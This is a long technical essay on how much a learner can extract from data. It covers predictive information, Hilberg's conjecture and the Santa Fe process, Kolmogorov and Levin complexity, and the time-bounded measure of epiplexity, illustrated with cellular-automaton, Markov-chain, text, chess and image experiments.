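Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, separate the two by measuring predictive information, the bits that a sequence's past gives about its future. If S(N) is the entropy of a stretch of N symbols, then a past and a future of N symbols each share

S(N) + S(N) − S(2N)

Ten tosses of a fair coin give 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 bits of information about the next ten. If a sequence instead alternates between 0 and 1, and either digit is equally likely to come first, any stretch of it has an entropy of 1 bit. The past then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit about the future, which is the information needed to specify the starting digit.

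Entropy usually contains a part that grows in proportion to the length, so one can write

S(N) = hN + S₁(N)

where h is the entropy rate. The hN terms cancel in the subtraction, so noise contributes nothing. When the future is very long, the predictive information is exactly S₁(N). It is also the total number of extra bits that a predictor spends on the first N symbols because it knows only the range of possible sources and not which one it faces. Solomonoff's bound limits the same kind of loss for a single source, while predictive information averages it over a range of sources.

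How much an inductor has to learn from the same text depends heavily on the range of tables it considers possible. If it already knows the toy writer's table, it can learn at most 20 bits about the future from the past, because only the last 20 bits affect what comes next. If it doesn't know the table and every table is equally likely, it gradually learns about a million bits of the table from the past.

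Bialek and colleagues demonstrated the possible patterns of growth with three simulated rows of a billion spins each. Spins are tiny magnets that point up or down, so a row of them can represent a string of binary digits. In the first row, each spin influenced only its neighbours, always with the same strength. In the second, the simulation drew a new random strength every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influenced one another, though more weakly, and the simulation redrew all the strengths, also every 400,000 spins.

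The total entropy grew in proportion to length in every row. Bialek and colleagues subtracted that proportional part and called the remainder S₁. It stayed constant for the unchanging strength, grew logarithmically when there was a single strength to learn, and grew as a power of the length when there were many. Longer stretches of the row with many strengths kept revealing weaker influences over greater distances.

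Physical laws with a few unknown constants belong with the logarithmic case. For k constants and n observations, the predictive information is roughly

(k/2) · log n bits

Hutter's code length includes ½ log n bits per parameter for n observations. If the laws of physics are known except for the 26 dimensionless constants, adding this up over the constants gives about 260 bits to learn from a million observations and about 345 from a hundred million. These figures assume that every observation depends on every constant. They leave out the equations, which would add a fixed number of bits.

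These useful bits are a tiny fraction of a noisy record. For the sensor with 4.05 bits of noise per reading, a million readings contain about four million bits of noise and perhaps 260 bits about the constants. Bialek and colleagues show that for any source with an entropy rate above zero, the fraction of useful bits tends towards zero as the record gets longer. They also note evidence that simple physical systems can produce power-law growth, and computer simulations suggest the same for some cellular automata (grids of cells like the Game of Life). An inductor may therefore have a lot to learn even from a source with short laws.

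### A text that keeps revealing facts

Predictive information in language may grow as a power law. Later researchers restated Hilberg's claim that entropy per character declines steadily, removing the requirement that the entropy rate be zero. In this version, known as Hilberg's conjecture, the predictive information between two adjacent blocks of length n grows like n^β for some β between 0 and 1.

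Łukasz Dębowski devised a toy source that behaves this way, called the Santa Fe process. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (Dębowski, 2017) describes it as a stream of statements about an endless list of yes-or-no questions. Each statement consists of a number k and the answer to question k. The source picks k at random, with a probability proportional to 1/k^α for some α above 1, so a few questions come up constantly and most come up very rarely. The answer to a question takes one bit to encode the first time it appears and no bits after that, because the source never contradicts itself.

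Take α = 2. The source then picks fact 1 about 61 per cent of the time, fact 2 about 15 per cent and fact 1,000 about once in 1.6 million statements. The expected number of different facts in n statements is

Σ [1 − (1 − p_k)^n] ≈ 1.38 √n

where p_k is the probability of picking fact k. The table compares this with the bits from the 26 constants.

| Observations or statements | Bits about 26 constants | Facts seen in the Santa Fe process |
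|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 170 | 138 |
| 1 million | 260 | 1,380 |
| 100 million | 345 | 13,800 |
| 1 trillion | 520 | 1.38 million |

Each hundredfold increase in the data gives the inductor about 86 more bits of information about the constants but multiplies the number of facts it knows by ten. New facts still become rarer, falling from one in about 1,450 statements after a million statements to one in about 14,500 after a hundred million.

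In general the number of facts grows like n^(1/α), so β equals 1/α. When α is 1.25, β is 0.8 and a million statements reveal about 85,000 facts instead of 1,380.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls the list of answers the knowledge and the sequence of numbers the narration. A corpus of biographies resembles the Santa Fe process in that it repeats the birth dates of famous people many times and mentions those of obscure people once. But the Santa Fe process has no grammar, plot or argument. Dębowski concludes that a power law can indicate a large memory without indicating a complex structure in the everyday sense.

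### Why the supply of fixed facts has to run out

If an author's facts are part of the source, the power law cannot continue indefinitely. Suppose the source contains a fixed, incompressible list of one-bit facts, and a text reveals m of them. Any exact description of the text must include those m bits and the source's random choices, so the text's complexity averages at least about H + m, where H is the entropy those choices give the text. But by Grünwald and Vitányi's inequality, the average complexity can be at most about H + K(source), plus the bits needed to specify the text's length. So m can't be much larger than K(source), and a billion-bit author can reveal at most about a billion such facts.

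By Dębowski's 2017 theorem, a source whose texts keep revealing fixed, incompressible facts at a power-law rate has a probability distribution that no program can compute. Its K is therefore infinite, so Solomonoff's bound would not apply to it.

The limit could take a very long time to notice. A Santa Fe process with only a billion facts would follow the square-root law until its rarest facts started to appear, after around 10^18 statements. A person who made one statement per second for a century would make about three billion statements and reveal about 78,000 of the facts, so no record of one person's speech could show that the list was finite.

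One exception is a program of a few lines that produces a Santa Fe text of any length by tossing a coin whenever a new fact comes up and storing the answer for later. The predictive information in this text follows the same power law for ever, because the first half always contains answers that recur in the second half. But the source has a tiny K, because the answers count as random outcomes instead of parts of the program. An ideal inductor therefore predicts almost as well as somebody who knows the source, even though anybody reading a particular text keeps learning new facts from it.

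We can likewise treat the facts a real author knows as part of the source or as chance. If we treat them as chance, K(source) is small, but predictive information still shows that an inductor can learn from the text.

### How good is the evidence from text?

Hilberg's conjecture began with little evidence. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), Hilberg saw about a dozen data points lying roughly on a straight line, and Shannon's data covered only up to about 100 characters. Most later estimates of β used compression programs. One can compress two adjacent passages separately and together, and treat the saving from compressing them together as predictive information.

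The saving may come from the compressor itself, because a slow-learning compressor does better on a longer passage even when the source has few parameters. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that the Lempel–Ziv method, which replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, gives close to power-law growth for such a source as well as for text. A better code, the switch distribution, gave logarithmic growth for the source with few parameters and power-law growth for text. That comparison is much more convincing than the Lempel–Ziv result alone.

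*A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) shows that a single text can provide an upper limit on β under certain assumptions, but even a good code cannot establish from one text that β is above zero.

In his 2017 paper, Dębowski also counted word-like strings in 35 of Shakespeare's plays, using a compression method called PPM to choose their length. The count grew in steps that roughly followed a power law, but it did not follow one when he shuffled all the characters. He had proved that the number of facts in a text cannot grow at a faster power-law rate than the number of these strings. But the number of strings can grow without the number of facts growing, and he called his conclusion about facts a form of weak inductive inference. He had also built a variant of the Santa Fe process whose predictive information follows a power law although the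 number of inferable facts, as he defines it, does not.

The most detailed measurements come from Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They used four language models with up to 70 billion parameters on 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents. They calculated each passage's code length with and without the preceding text of equal length as context. The difference, which measures the information the two passages share, grew approximately as a power law over a thousandfold increase in length. Estimates of the exponent β were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents, so doubling the length of both passages multiplied the shared information by about 1.5.

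Lufkin and colleagues then tested a stronger prediction. If the pattern is the same at every scale, doubling the lengths of both the past and the future should multiply the shared information by 2^β, even when the past is much longer or shorter than the future. The measurements matched this closely for pasts of 8 to 64 kilobytes. Shuffling distant chunks of the past while leaving the nearest in place made the shared information grow more slowly. The result does not extend to computer code or formal mathematical proofs, which did not follow a single power law.

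The difference in code lengths is a proxy for predictive information, and Lufkin and colleagues warn that it need not equal or bound the true value. The models had already learned English, so the difference measures only what one part of a document adds for a reader who knows the language, such as its topic, characters and vocabulary.

Scheibner and colleagues measured long-range structure in web text without a language model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance from each other. The information that one character gives about another fell very slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.12, over at least a hundredfold range of distances. On Wikipedia, this information was smaller and seemed to drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters. Correlations between pairs are only a small part of predictive information, but they show that the long-range structure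 is in the text and not only in the models' scores.

Researchers also disagree about where the pattern comes from. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) treats the context as evidence about a text's "effective grammar", the hidden variables that govern the text. In this account, code lengths fall because a longer context determines the grammar more precisely. The formula fits the measured code lengths, but it fits almost equally well across a wide range of settings, so the fit is not strong evidence for this mechanism.

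Estimates of β vary with the method. Lufkin and colleagues cite values of about 0.95 from Lempel–Ziv compression and 0.57 to 0.76 from an earlier study with language models, while Dębowski reports about 0.8 from PPM on corpora of billions of words in many languages. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), entropy estimates converge so slowly that the observed growth might be an effect of limited text length. There is good evidence that books keep providing useful information over tens of thousands of characters, but it can't establish whether a power law holds for much longer texts. A power law must eventually fail for a source with a finite program and fixed facts.

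### Physics from text, and text from physics

So far each source has had its own bill, but an inductor that has learned one source may need fewer bits for the other. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity measures the saving. Let L be a program for the laws of physics and C a corpus of text. One can describe both by describing L first and then C with L's help, or the other way round. Apart from small terms that grow at most logarithmically,

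K(L) + K(C | L) = K(L and C together) = K(C) + K(L | C)

Rearranging the outer terms shows that the saving is the same in both directions:

K(C) − K(C | L) = K(L) − K(L | C)

The right-hand side cannot exceed K(L). Knowing the laws therefore shortens the description of any corpus by at most about 160,000 bits.

Giving an ideal inductor the laws of physics separately saves only the bits needed to state them, even if the corpus includes a reference book with millions of digits of melting points and spectral lines. Someone with the laws and unlimited computing time could calculate many of those values, but the shortest description of the corpus would already use the laws to calculate them if that saved bits.

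Given a corpus that contains physics textbooks, an ideal inductor needs very few extra bits to specify the laws of physics. A program can point to the right passage, which takes about 40 bits even in a corpus of 365 billion bits, and then convert the textbook's notation into code. If the corpus also contains a thousand rival theories, choosing the correct one takes about ten more bits. The conversion probably takes up most of the program, since textbooks assume the reader knows mathematics, although the corpus may explain that as well. The textbooks could supply only the laws that physicists have found, so the program would still have to specify any undiscovered ones itself.

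Suppose a corpus has a complexity of a billion bits and a 1,000-bit program can extract the laws from it. The table gives the length of each description in bits.

| Order | First description | Second description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, then corpus | 160,000 bits | 999,841,000 bits | 1,000,001,000 bits |
| Corpus, then laws | 1,000,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000,001,000 bits |

Learning either the laws or the corpus first saves 159,000 bits on learning the other. That is 99.4 per cent of the information in the laws but only 0.016 per cent of the information in the corpus. By Rathmanner and Hutter's limit on future errors, an inductor that has read the corpus has very little left to learn about the laws. An inductor that has learned only the laws still has nearly all of the corpus to learn.

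A physical record and a corpus can have more in common than the laws of physics. The camera on a London street records some of the same history as the corpus, so the saving could exceed 160,000 bits.

The totals in the table are equal because of a general property of Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues point out that two objects contain the same total information whichever one the observer receives first. The order of study therefore affects when an ideal inductor learns the laws, but not how much it has to learn in total.

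## What changes when the learner's computing time is limited?

An ideal inductor can use the shortest program that produces its data, even if that program would run for longer than the age of the universe. For example, if nothing is random and the universe's initial state has a short description, a program that produces twenty novels by simulating physics is about 200,000 bits long. It would have to simulate the universe from its beginning until the last novel was published.

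A theory of learning can account for running time by giving slow programs less prior weight or by excluding every program that exceeds a time limit. A mild penalty may hardly affect a program that generates the data by simulating physics, but a realistic limit excludes it.

### A charge for running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges one bit for each doubling of the running time. The Levin complexity of a string x is

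Kt(x) = min over programs q of [ length(q) + log t(q) ]

where t(q) is the number of steps that q takes to print x. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion) costs 1,040 bits. So does a program of 1,020 bits that finishes in 2^20 steps (about a million).

This exchange rate comes from a method of running all programs side by side. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a version called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps. Longer programs get less time because there can be many more of them. Both example programs first finish in phase 1,040. FAST eventually prints every computable string as quickly as the string's fastest program, up to a constant factor, but that factor can be around 2^1,000 for a 1,000-bit program.

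Schmidhuber turned FAST into a prior by giving each phase half the weight of the one before, since each phase takes about twice as much computing. Under this speed prior, the weight of x is at most 2^−Kt(x). A single program with running time t contributes roughly 2^(−2 × length) / t. Length counts twice because, for the same running time, a longer program first finishes in a later phase and also has less weight within every phase. Doubling the running time halves the contribution, and adding one bit to the program quarters it.

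### The price of simulating a universe

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations so far. The base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is about 399, so simulating that many steps adds about 400 bits to the Levin complexity. The description of the novels through physics grows from 200,000 to 200,400 bits, still far below the 12 million bits needed to encode their text directly.

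An error in Lloyd's estimate would make little difference. Schmidhuber cites a limit of 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. Multiplying this by roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang gives 4 × 10^121 operations, which adds just five bits.

However, Lloyd's operations are quantum operations, and an ordinary computer may need vastly more steps to reproduce them. A program that simulates n two-state quantum systems by brute force has to update a list of 2^n numbers, so the logarithm of its running time is at least n. The time penalty then exceeds the 12 million bits for the novels once the simulation contains 12 million such systems, far fewer than the atoms in a grain of dust. If each of the Earth's 10^50 atoms counts as one system, the penalty is 10^50 bits.

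A quantum computer would not need exponential time for this task, but an ordinary computer may, though nobody has proved this. The choice of reference machine can therefore matter much more for Levin complexity than for K. If one ordinary machine takes the square of another's running time, the time term for Lloyd's 10^120 steps only doubles, from 400 bits to 800. Replacing a quantum computer with an ordinary one could add 10^50 bits. The invariance theorem does not limit this difference, because it bounds differences in program length, not running time.

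The simulation would be unusable even with a running-time penalty of only 400 bits. FAST needs about 2^k steps to reach a string whose Levin complexity is k, so it would find the description of the novels after around 2^200,400 steps. Someone who already had the right program would still have to run it. Finzi and colleagues give 10^25 arithmetic operations as an example of a large compute budget, about as many as it took to train the language model Llama 3 70B. Simulating Lloyd's universe would take 10^95 times as many, and a brute-force quantum simulation would use all 10^25 on a single update of about 83 two-state systems. A hard limit of this size therefore rules out both kinds of simulation, however short their descriptions are.

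### Measures of structure without a time limit

A learner without enough time to run the shortest program needs another model of the data, and the length of that model shows how much the learner has to acquire. Mathematicians had earlier tried to measure a string's structure separately from its noise, but without limiting computing time. Kolmogorov observed in the 1970s that a random string has almost the highest possible complexity but is among the least interesting, because its randomness is nearly all there is to know about it.

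A measure called sophistication makes this precise. A string x is typical of a set that contains it if no description picks x out of the set in a shorter way than giving its number in a list of the members. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program for a set of which x is typical. A string of a thousand zeros is typical of the set that contains only that string, and a string of a thousand coin tosses is typical of the set of all strings of that length. Both sets have short programs, so both strings have low sophistication.

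Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one. Finzi and colleagues explain that such a proof would also prove that the string has high Kolmogorov complexity, so Chaitin's limit on proofs of Kolmogorov complexity applies to sophistication too.

The measure can also count as noise what a learner would regard as structure. The toy writer's record is typical of the records its own million-bit table produces, but also of the much larger set of records from all possible tables. A very short program describes that larger set, so the record has low sophistication and its table counts as noise. A novel may have low sophistication for a similar reason, if it is typical of the texts a simple simulated universe could produce at a given address.

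Aaronson encountered this problem in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, which discusses a question from the physicist Sean Carroll about why the complexity of a physical system seems to rise and then fall, although its entropy only rises. When milk is first added to coffee, the picture is simple. It becomes intricate as tendrils of milk spread, and simple again once the liquids have mixed. But a program can describe the set of all states the cup might reach after t steps using only the starting state, the mixing rule and t, so the sophistication of the state almost never exceeds log t plus a constant. After 10^120 steps, log t is only about 400 bits.

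Aaronson suggested limiting the running time of both the program that generates typical members of the set and the program that picks out the actual state given such samples. Without the first limit, the measure stays below about log t. Without the second, it would probably keep rising after the milk had mixed, because a slow program could exploit tiny regularities that the fast generator had missed. He conjectured that with both limits the measure rises and falls as Carroll expected, but had no proof. He proposed testing this on a grid of black and white pixels that randomly swap places with their neighbours, using compressed file size as a rough substitute for the measure.

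Another candidate was logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett defined, roughly, as the number of steps the shortest program for a string takes to run. Aaronson argued that it doesn't suit the coffee example. The boundaries of the tendrils may take many bits to describe, but once a program has them, it can fill in the coffee and milk particles very quickly. A partly mixed cup can therefore have a long description and little depth. By contrast, the output of a simple rule that runs for a trillion steps without any shortcut has a short description and great depth.

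Simply adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication does not work either. One standard version splits a string's description into a program and an input, and counts only the program as structure. It requires the program to halt on every input, which rules out using a general-purpose interpreter as the program and putting all the information about the string in the input. Finzi and colleagues show that this requirement no longer rules out interpreters once there is a time limit, because an interpreter with a timer always halts. The same short interpreter then works for every string, so no string has much structure under this definition.

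### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues therefore went back to the two-part code and allowed only models that the learner can afford to run. Let T be the number of steps available. A permitted model P is a program that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any string and also draw random strings with those probabilities. The data X are a random variable, usually an entire dataset. Among the permitted programs, let P* be the one that minimises

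length(P) + expected log(1/P(X))

with ties going to the shortest program. The two parts of this minimum are the new measures:

epiplexity of X = length(P*)

time-bounded entropy of X = expected log(1/P*(X))

Epiplexity is the number of bits used to describe the model in the shortest code the learner can run within its time limit, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that code uses for the data given the model. For n bits of data, their sum is at most n plus a constant, because the learner can always treat the data as coin tosses. A million real coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity. A string that strictly alternates 0 and 1 has very little of either.

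Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode each symbol. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 1 bit over a million symbols, the estimate is half a million bits. Their second method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and encodes only the information needed to correct the student's probabilities at each step. This method is slower but produces an explicit code for the trained student. Its estimates are typically several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

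The choice between the methods matters because of a weakness in the definition. A short program can contain a learning procedure instead of the knowledge the procedure acquires, and its mistakes while it learns count as entropy. With equal amounts of training and test data, the area method gives this program the same total code length as a fully trained model. The shorter program would be chosen to break the tie, and nearly all the epiplexity would disappear. The student–teacher method avoids the tie when it encodes the trained model in fewer bits than the learning procedure's early mistakes would add.

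### A fast program that teaches almost nothing

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. The software library JAX, for example, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. In cryptography, a generator is secure if no test that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

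Finzi and colleagues prove that for n bits of output from such a generator, and a learner limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. To see why, suppose that a fast model could often encode the output in n − t bits or fewer. At most 2^(n−t) strings can have codes that short, so the model would succeed on at most a fraction 2^−t of coin-toss strings. If it succeeded noticeably more often on the generator's output, its code length would be a fast test for telling the two apart, and a secure generator allows no such test. Adding up the possible savings for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an average saving of at most about 1 + nε bits. The learner therefore has almost nothing to gain from any model longer than the one for coin tosses.

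Suppose a secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An ideal inductor can describe the output with the seed, the length and a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits in total. To the limited learner, the same output contains about a million bits of noise. The generator is short and fast, so a penalty for long running time would not count against it, but working backwards from the output to the seed takes too long.

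The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and secure generators cannot exist without them. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

This result weakens Schmidhuber's hope that the small program behind apparent quantum randomness may not be very hard to find. His speed prior leads him to expect that the program is also fast. He suggests that perhaps nobody has seen evidence of it because nobody has searched systematically, though he concedes that gaps in the data could hide a simple pattern. But a short, fast generator could also be cryptographically secure, in which case physicists with limited computing time would see only noise.

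The order of learning does not change the total information for an ideal inductor. Finzi and colleagues prove that it does for a polynomial-time learner, if there are one-way functions that permute the strings of a given length n. Predicting such a function's input from its output leaves more time-bounded entropy than predicting its output from its input, and the gap grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. For example, a reader who is given two large primes only has to multiply them to predict their product, while a reader who is given the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes.

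Another experiment tested the effect of order on Rule 30, a simple rule that researchers believe is one-way but have not proved to be. A network that used the starting row to predict the result of eight steps reached the lowest possible loss, but networks that predicted the starting row from the result did not.

The same assumption about one-way functions guarantees that some data have high epiplexity, but the proven lower bound is small. It grows in proportion to log n, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The proof also does not identify which data have this property. Larger amounts of epiplexity in real data have to be established by measurement.

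### Three rules of eight bits each

Rule 30 is an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers, the type of network used in most language models, a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The table gives their results for three rules.

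| Rule | New value of each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | None visible |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under Rule 15, the pattern moves to the right and its values reverse at every step. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the networks quickly learned the remaining shift. They made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly with more computing, so the estimated epiplexity was high.

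These measurements do not establish the true epiplexity of the three rules. Applying a rule 48 times to 64 cells takes only 3,072 updates, which a computer can do almost instantly. A learner free to use any program within the researchers' computing budget could run the rule directly, so both quantities would be small in all three cases. Finzi and colleagues expect their reliance on one kind of network and training method to cause only minor errors in most cases, but here that reliance determines the result, because the networks had to produce the final row in one go and did not learn to run the rule directly.

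In a further experiment on Rule 54, networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. One group predicted it directly. Another had to write out the row after every four steps and use the earlier rows to predict the next, which gave these networks a way to find the rule. With small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total description and the model became much shorter. Writing out the row only every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no advantage.

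Finzi and colleagues attribute the change to gliders, small patterns produced by Rule 54 that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without enough computing time to simulate 64 steps can still predict part of the result by learning the types of glider, their speeds and the outcomes of their collisions. This takes a longer model than the eight-bit rule, but less computing. Once a network has enough computing time to apply the rule repeatedly, it no longer needs this information about gliders. The sudden drop in model length fits this explanation well, although it is only indirect evidence of what the networks had learned.

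This gives a precise sense in which a limited learner can learn more than the source contains. The researchers propose the same explanation for the Game of Life, where larger boards should require longer catalogues of moving objects, but they have not proved it. They consider the drop in their experiment unusual, but expect more computing to reveal more structure for natural data and realistic budgets.

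### Inferences that the source never made

Rule 30 can produce structure as well as noise if part of the starting row is missing. Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 32 cells, applied Rule 30 four times and hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h from 0 to 5. The network received the remaining cells and predicted the final row one cell at a time. The generating program only has to run the rule forwards and delete a few cells, while the network has to infer which of the 2^h possible values of the hidden cells fits the cells it has already received.

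The networks' loss on the final row eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, because the hidden cells hold h bits of information. The computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as expected if the networks learned to test all 2^h candidates (32 when h is 5). The estimated epiplexity also grew with h. This pattern can't continue forever under a fixed computing budget, because a hundred hidden cells would give about 10^30 candidates, and a learner that had to test them all would never finish.

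A second task allowed a kind of inference that needs much less computation. It used Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had eight symbols, and a table with one row per symbol gave the chances for the next symbol. The researchers drew a new random table for each sequence, hid some of its rows, and showed the network the remaining rows followed by 512 symbols from the chain.

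The network can look up the next symbol's probabilities when the current symbol's row is visible, but otherwise has to estimate them from what followed the same symbol earlier in the sequence. The networks first learned to look up visible rows and later learned to estimate hidden ones, and their final loss matched the best achievable by combining the two methods. Epiplexity was higher when only some of the rows were hidden than when all or none were, because only that case required both methods. The program that produced the sequences always had the full table and never estimated anything.

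Finzi and colleagues apply this idea to human authors with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the culprit's name. To predict the name reliably, a reader has to work it out from the evidence. The author may never have made that inference, because authors can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues.

Learning detective work saves few bits in any single book. With ten equally likely suspects, the culprit's name takes 3.3 bits to encode. A reader who gives one suspect a 90 per cent chance, divides the rest equally among the others and is right nine times out of ten needs 0.8 bits on average. This saves 2.5 bits in a novel that takes about 600,000 bits at 1 bit per character. If a model of detective reasoning takes 10,000 bits, including it shortens the total description only after about 4,000 mysteries, unless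 the same reasoning helps predict other text. A learner might also find a shortcut, such as favouring the least likely suspect in a genre where that suspect is often guilty, so good predictions of the name would not prove that it had understood the evidence.

Some hidden causes give the learner nothing to learn. For example, an author can print the product of two large primes on the first page and its factors on the last. To predict the factors, the learner must make an inference that the author never made. If no feasible method exists, the factors are noise to the learner. Such an inference adds to epiplexity only when the learner can find a way to make it within its computing time.

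Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of some data can exceed the length of the program that generates them, even for a learner with more time than the generator. With unlimited time, the excess would disappear, because a short program could try every possible hidden cause and keep those that fit.

### What a limited learner needs from each source

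A short model is enough when the learner has time to run the physical laws, as with the regular motion of the planets. A short model is also enough for photon noise in an image, because there is nothing further to predict. A long model becomes useful when the laws are too slow to run but their results contain patterns that a faster method can use.

Chess shows how much the size of a program can depend on its computing time. The rules take a few hundred bytes, and a short program that examines every possible continuation would play perfectly given enough time. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, cannot search that far, and Finzi and colleagues note that its network has tens of millions of parameters.

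They also trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, three short formulas that describe a chaotic flow. The model had to predict the state of the system 30 Lyapunov times ahead, by which point a small initial error has grown by a factor of about e^30, or 10^13. Knowing the starting state to 10 bits gave the model almost no advantage over not knowing it. But the model learned how often the system visits each region. This distribution, which is shaped like a butterfly, follows from the equations but is hard to find without a great deal of calculation.

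Already calculated results can therefore be more useful to a limited learner than the laws they follow from. An ideal inductor could calculate the melting points in a reference book from the laws, but a learner that cannot do the calculations has to store them. Storing 100,000 values at 10 bits each takes up to a million bits, about six times the length of Hutter's ten-page program. A corpus that contains such values can save that learner far more bits in encoding a physical record than a statement of the laws would.

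For the same reason, a learner with limited time cannot use physics as a short description of human authors. The atoms of an author's brain may determine the next sentence, but the learner cannot calculate it from them and needs a model of language, people and the subject of the text. Finzi and colleagues allow that far simpler programs might model natural data by directly simulating the laws of physics. But they think the required computing is probably out of reach for any observer that could physically exist, and they conclude that natural data have high epiplexity for all practical purposes.

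## What have models trained on text and on physical data learned?

Finzi and colleagues trained the same type of network on web text, chess games and small pictures to compare how much epiplexity each kind of data has. Web text had the most, followed by chess games and then the pictures, although the pictures contained the most total information.

### Characters, chess moves and pixels

Finzi and colleagues took the text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and kept only documents that use 96 common characters. The games came from Lichess, an online chess site. The pictures came from CIFAR-5M, a set of images of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers converted each picture to grey and read it row by row, which gives a sequence of 1,024 brightness values between 0 and 255. The networks had up to 160 million parameters and predicted one character or one pixel at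 a time. Training a network and then encoding the data with it could take at most 6 × 10^18 operations.

Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three cases. More than 99 per cent of the information in the pictures was random to the networks, because they could not predict the exact brightness of each pixel. The paper's main text and appendix give the amount of data from each source as 5 billion tokens (here, single characters or pixels), but the chart's caption gives 1 billion. Larger datasets usually have more epiplexity, so the absolute amounts of epiplexity depend on which number is right, but the ranking compares equal numbers of tokens either way.

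The total for the pictures is large partly because of how they are encoded. A pixel with 256 possible values can carry up to 8 bits, while a character from a set of 96 can carry at most 6.6.

These pictures are also a poor substitute for scientific measurements. Nakkiran and colleagues released CIFAR-5M in 2020, and they sampled its pictures from a generative neural network trained on real photographs, so some of the randomness comes from that network's random numbers instead of from photons or a camera. The chess games are not purely human data either, because people could choose only moves that the short rules of chess allow.

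### Estimates for a trillion tokens

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws, which are formulas that other researchers had fitted to the losses of many trained networks:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the kind of data. The last term shrinks as training goes on. For a very large network, the area method then gives approximately

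epiplexity = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly the loss falls as the amount of training data grows. For language, β is 0.285, so ten times as much data divides the data-dependent term of the loss by only 1.9, and the network keeps learning late in training. For 16-by-16-pixel images, β is 0.82, so the same increase divides that term by 6.6, and the network soon has little left to learn.

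Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for a trillion tokens and a budget of 10^25 operations. Language again had the most epiplexity and images had the least. The table gives values calculated from their formulas and constants for a trillion tokens with unlimited computing, converted to bits. Limiting the budget to 10^25 operations lowers the figure for language from about 90 billion bits to about 80 billion.

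| Data | β | Epiplexity, billions of bits | Time-bounded entropy, trillions of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.285 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Pictures, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Pictures, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.820 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Pictures, 16 × 16 VQ codes | 0.441 | 14 | 6.1 |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 VQ codes | 0.560 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 VQ codes | 0.718 | 7.5 | 1.7 |

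In vector quantisation (VQ), a separate network replaces each small patch of a picture with the closest match from a fixed list of patterns before the picture reaches the main network. This removes fine detail, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that it lets the main network concentrate on larger structures, such as objects. The table's epiplexity estimate for VQ codes is about three times the highest estimate for raw pixels. However, the list of patterns already contains structure extracted from pictures, and the VQ estimate doesn't count that structure.

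Video has about half as much epiplexity as pictures encoded at the same resolution, and much less entropy. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to consecutive frames often being nearly the same. A trillion tokens of video therefore cover fewer scenes than a trillion tokens of still pictures.

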